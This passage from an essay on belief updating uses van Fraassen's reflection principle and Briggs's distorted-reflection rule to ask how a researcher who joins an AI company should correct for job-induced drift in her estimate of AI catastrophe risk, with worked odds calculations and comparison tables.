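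Under this rule, whether Cohen may keep his belief depends on what he knows about the two universities. If he thinks they trained philosophers equally well, his group could well be the one that went wrong. Suppose instead he had reason to think that W. V. Quine, the distinction's leading critic, had charmed his Harvard students into agreeing with him, while Oxford's A. J. Ayer was too dull to do the same. Cohen could then keep his belief, because he would have a reason to trust Oxford more that didn't depend on the distinction being sound.

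The researcher can't treat the company's staff and outsiders as equals in this way, because the staff have both better evidence and more reason to misread it.

### Why learning alone leaves the average unchanged

The reflection principle is the rule that a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 and defended it again in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995). The principle follows from Bayes' rule for anyone who will change her mind only by learning.

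Suppose the researcher imagines 300 equally likely ways the future could go, and 60 of them end in catastrophe, which gives her 20%. At the company she will see confidential test results. In 200 of the futures the results are reassuring, and 20 of those 200 still end in catastrophe. In the other 100 the results are worrying, and 40 end in catastrophe. She will therefore move to 10% or to 40%:

2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40% = 20%

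She learns from the results only which group of futures she is in. Each of the 60 catastrophes belongs to one group or the other, so the average can't change.

In this example, the researcher has a two-in-three chance of becoming less worried, even though there is no drift. If many people in her position joined companies with unrelated risks, about two-thirds of them would lower their estimates, but the rest would raise theirs by twice as much. Anyone who surveyed them and counted only how many had become less worried could mistake this for bias.

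In one of van Fraassen's examples, a weather forecaster breaks the rule. In the evening he announces a 50% chance of rain, but under his own procedures, any data that could arrive overnight will lead him to announce less than 20% in the morning. Either the evening forecast is too high or his procedures are faulty. For people with only vague opinions, van Fraassen requires only that their present view lie within the range of views they think they may come to hold.

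He originally supported the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if one of the company's safeguards fails an outside test. The researcher puts the chance of failure at 20%, so she thinks $20 is a fair price and buys the ticket. If she is sure that next month she will put the chance at 12%, whatever she learns, she knows she will then be willing to sell the ticket for $12. That sale would lose her $8 whether or not the safeguard fails.

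By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on arguments of this kind. Briggs (2009) argues in *Distorted Reflection* that such a loss shows only that the bettor doubts her future judgement, which can be reasonable. If the job will distort her view of the safeguard, her mistake will be selling the ticket for $12, and she could prevent that by giving it to a friend to keep.

### Two reasons to expect a lower estimate

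Now suppose the researcher considers what has happened to people like her and makes a forecast. She thinks there are two chances in three that she will say about 5% in two years' time, and one in three that she will say 25%. Her average expected estimate is then about 12%:

2/3 × 5.3% + 1/3 × 25% = 11.8%

Her estimate is 20% today, and she expects it to fall to about 12% on average. She may expect this because she trusts the company's evidence. If she thinks people who study that evidence carefully become less worried, and are right to, she should move to 12% now, because she has already learned something about the danger.

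Adopting a view now because you expect to hold it later can feel premature. Briggs takes an example from the philosopher Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small university believes he has made a great discovery, but he knows that most scientists like him come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. He may want to stand by his hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs argues that if the scientist is sure his later doubts will be justified, he should adopt them now.

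The other possible reason is that she expects the job to distort her judgement. In that case her forecast is not evidence about AI, so she should stay at 20% today and correct her estimate later. Briggs illustrates this with an example from a 1991 paper by David Christensen, in which a drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it has no reason to become more confident that she can fly. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's original principle as applying to learning or other favourable changes of belief, which would exclude the drug.

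Another of Briggs's exceptions involves ordinary forgetting. A woman eating spaghetti expects that in a year she will have forgotten this meal and will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She will then put the chance that she had it tonight at 10%, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating it. The researcher could similarly forget the details of the arguments behind her 20% estimate. Her estimate might then fall without any new evidence or any wish to feel better about her job.

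In another case, a traveller walks to Shangri-La over the mountains. He knows that if he had gone by sea, monks would have replaced his memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains. When he arrives, he will think it only 50% likely that he came by the mountains, although nobody has touched his memory. Knowing about a possible distortion can therefore make a person doubt a sound belief. This could happen to a researcher who has learned a great deal at work but can't rule out that her views have merely drifted.

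Briggs's own example is the closest to taking a job. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at the fictional William James University, where all the professors think people can choose what to believe. She expects that she would leave it believing in God. That expectation is a reason to become more confident now that God exists if the university would open her to real evidence she had been missing, but not if it would only ruin her standards. The university might also give her some real evidence and teach her to overvalue it, and then she should increase her confidence by less.

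To cover all of these cases, Briggs proposes a more general rule:

what a later estimate is worth today = later estimate − expected distortion

For example, suppose a magician called Persi will tell a friend how a coin landed and persuade the friend that he knows. The friend is now 90% sure that Persi will know, and otherwise Persi will be guessing. If Persi reports heads, the friend will become certain of it. But Persi will be right in the 90% of cases where he knows and in half of the other 10%, so today the friend should be only 95% confident that such a report would be right, which makes the expected distortion five points.

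This rule follows from the laws of probability alone, so it can't be used to work out how large the distortion will be. If the researcher thinks her expected fall is equally likely to be all learning or all distortion, her estimate today should be about 16%, halfway between 12% and 20%.

### How to correct a later estimate

Suppose she decides that the job will distort her judgement by halving the odds she gives to catastrophe, whatever she learns. To correct a later estimate, she has to double its odds. An estimate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18%.

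| What she says later | Odds, as a fraction | Doubled | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1/18 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 8% | 2/23 | 4/23 | 15% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 2/9 | 18% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 40% |

This distortion would turn justified estimates of 10% or 40% into the 5.3% or 25% she forecasts. Correcting for it brings the average of her expected estimates back to 20%.

It makes sense to correct the odds because evidence multiplies odds, and this distortion would too. Adding a fixed eight points would turn a later estimate of 1% into 9%, which implies a far larger distortion than turning 40% into 48%.

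She should also say whether a figure already includes the correction. If she estimates the risk at 10%, corrects it to 18% and tells a friend who knows about her plan only the 18% figure, the friend may double the odds again and arrive at 31%.

Van Fraassen describes people who do something similar without any arithmetic. They have chilblains, which hurt when rain is coming. If the condition gets worse, they predict rain only when the pain is stronger than before. He thinks people can treat their own inclinations to believe things in the same way. In his example, a scientist learns that a dietary deficiency causes materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should answer that, being "forewarned", he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency were too strong for him to do so, what he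 said afterwards would no longer count as his opinion, and the reflection principle wouldn't apply to it.

The best argument for trusting one's later self is that the researcher can influence what she will come to believe. If she promises to weigh the evidence fairly, the promise may make her more likely to do so. Van Fraassen illustrates the difference between a commitment and a forecast with a marriage proposal. The man wants a commitment, but the woman answers that she fully intends to marry and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage.

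However, people with chilblains find out within a day whether it rained, so they can tell when their pain has become a worse guide. The researcher can't check her estimates of catastrophe this way. She may also not notice any bias in herself, just as the forensic experts didn't notice theirs. Van Fraassen's defence covers people who can keep their opinions under control and people who have lost that ability. It fits less well with someone sincere and sensible whose estimates are consistently a little too low. A job probably leads to this more often than to a loss of control.

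### Refusing to move, or trusting the later self

If a new employee decides in advance never to move from her 20% estimate toward her colleagues' views, she favors her earlier influences over her later ones, even where the later ones include better evidence. She may reasonably think she was less biased when she made the estimate, before anyone paid her. But she may have taken much of it from friends or teachers who worry about AI, and she might have arrived with 2% if she had studied in a different department.

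The policy also causes a distortion of its own if she refuses only to become less worried. In the earlier example, she would stay at 20% after reassuring results and rise to 40% after worrying ones:

2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 40% = 26.7%

She would then expect her estimate to rise by almost seven points on average, nearly as much as the fall she was trying to prevent.

Alternatively, she could trust her later self, who will know everything she knows now and more. Carlsmith leaned this way when he declined to rule out moving toward his colleagues' views. But she should trust her later self fully only if that self will also be no more biased than she is now. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) distinguishes experts, to whom people should defer entirely, from fools, whom they should ignore, and places friends and people's own past and future selves in between.

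How the policies compare depends on the size of the distortion. The table uses the example in which the evidence justifies 10% or 40%. It shows the average squared distance, in percentage points, between her final estimate and the one the evidence justifies. Squaring makes large mistakes count for more, and a lower score is better.

| Effect of the job on her odds | Keeps 20% | Trusts her later estimate | Doubles her later odds |
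|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 143 |
| Halves them | 200 | 90 | 0 |
| Divides them by three | 200 | 186 | 35 |
| Divides them by four | 200 | 256 | 90 |

If the job halves her odds, she does better to trust her later estimate than to keep the old one, because she has learned enough to make up for the bias. But if it divides them by four, she does better to keep her old estimate of 20%. Doubling the odds to correct for bias works best in every row except the first. There she has no bias, and doubling does almost as much damage as ignoring the evidence, so it isn't a safe precaution.

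How much she learns also matters. Suppose the company's private evidence would justify only a small move from 20%, to 18% (two chances in three) or 24% (one in three). If the job still halves her odds, keeping 20% scores 8 and trusting her later estimate scores 80, where lower is better. An employee with little access to important evidence therefore has much less reason to defer to her later self than one who runs the tests.

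### Finding the size of the discount

No principle of rational belief can determine the right discount. Vavova says that how far to revise depends on how strong the influence is, how harmful it is, and how good one's reasons are for thinking it has had an effect. The direction of the influence matters too. A researcher whose job is to find flaws in the safeguards may become too worried, and would then need to lower her later odds. If she thinks she is as likely to overreact to good news as to bad, she may have no reason to expect her estimate to be too high rather than too low, even if her judgement is poor, and she would then need no discount.

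The existing experiments provide only a rough starting point. The debaters moved three or four percentage points toward their assigned side. If they began near 50%, their odds changed by a factor of about 1.15. The same factor would take the researcher from 20% to 18%.

She has good reason to choose a provisional discount before she starts. Once she works there, she shouldn't drop it just because she has seen the safeguards and is sure they work. The job may have distorted that confidence, so she would be repeating the volunteer's mistake about pet therapy. She can still change the discount if she finds independent evidence about her own judgement.

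Forecasts that could help researchers tell learning from drift would also give an employee some evidence of her own bias. Suppose that over two years she predicts the results of 200 outside attacks on the company's safeguards and gives each a 5% chance of succeeding. If about 10 succeed, she needs no correction for this kind of question. If 20 succeed, the true rate is 10%, and she should roughly double her odds. This would measure only her bias about safeguards. Her bias about catastrophe could be larger, because she gets no results that could correct it.
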